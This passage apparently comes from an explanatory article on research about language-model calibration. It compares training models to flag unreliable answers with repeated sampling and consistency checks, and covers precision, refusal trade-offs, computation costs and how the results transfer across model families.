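The main score combined precision with the share of the original model's correct answers that were kept. On that score, training beat repeated sampling for all eight models tested, though only narrowly with Gemma. With Llama, repeated sampling led to far fewer errors but made the model refuse many questions it could answer, so the better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Altinisik and colleagues also found that small Llama and Qwen models often failed to judge whether their samples agreed, which a stronger judge might fix.

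The training takes a lot of computation upfront. TriviaQA's training set has 87,622 questions, so creating one five-part example for each would mean generating about 438,000 short pieces of text before any training began. The trained model also still writes all five parts whenever it answers. If each part is about as long as an answer, that is four fewer pieces of text per question than eight samples and a comparison. It would then take about 110,000 questions to save as much text as the examples required, and more to make up for the training run. A popular chatbot would get there quickly, but a researcher with a few thousand questions would do better to draw samples.

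Sampling also has to be repeated for each new family of models, because training examples from one family may not have the same effect on another. Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer about 28% of the questions after training on its own examples, but only 0.3% after training on examples from Gemma 2 9B.

Whether training can teach a model to catch a mistake that every sample repeats depends on the training examples. Altinisik and colleagues discarded examples in which the model gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it, so their models weren't trained on such mistakes. Liu and Wang lowered the confidence assigned to any claim that the evidence didn't support, however consistently the model made it. A model trained that way could, in principle, learn to assign low confidence to a false claim that it repeats in every sample, such as the one about the Linden Medal.
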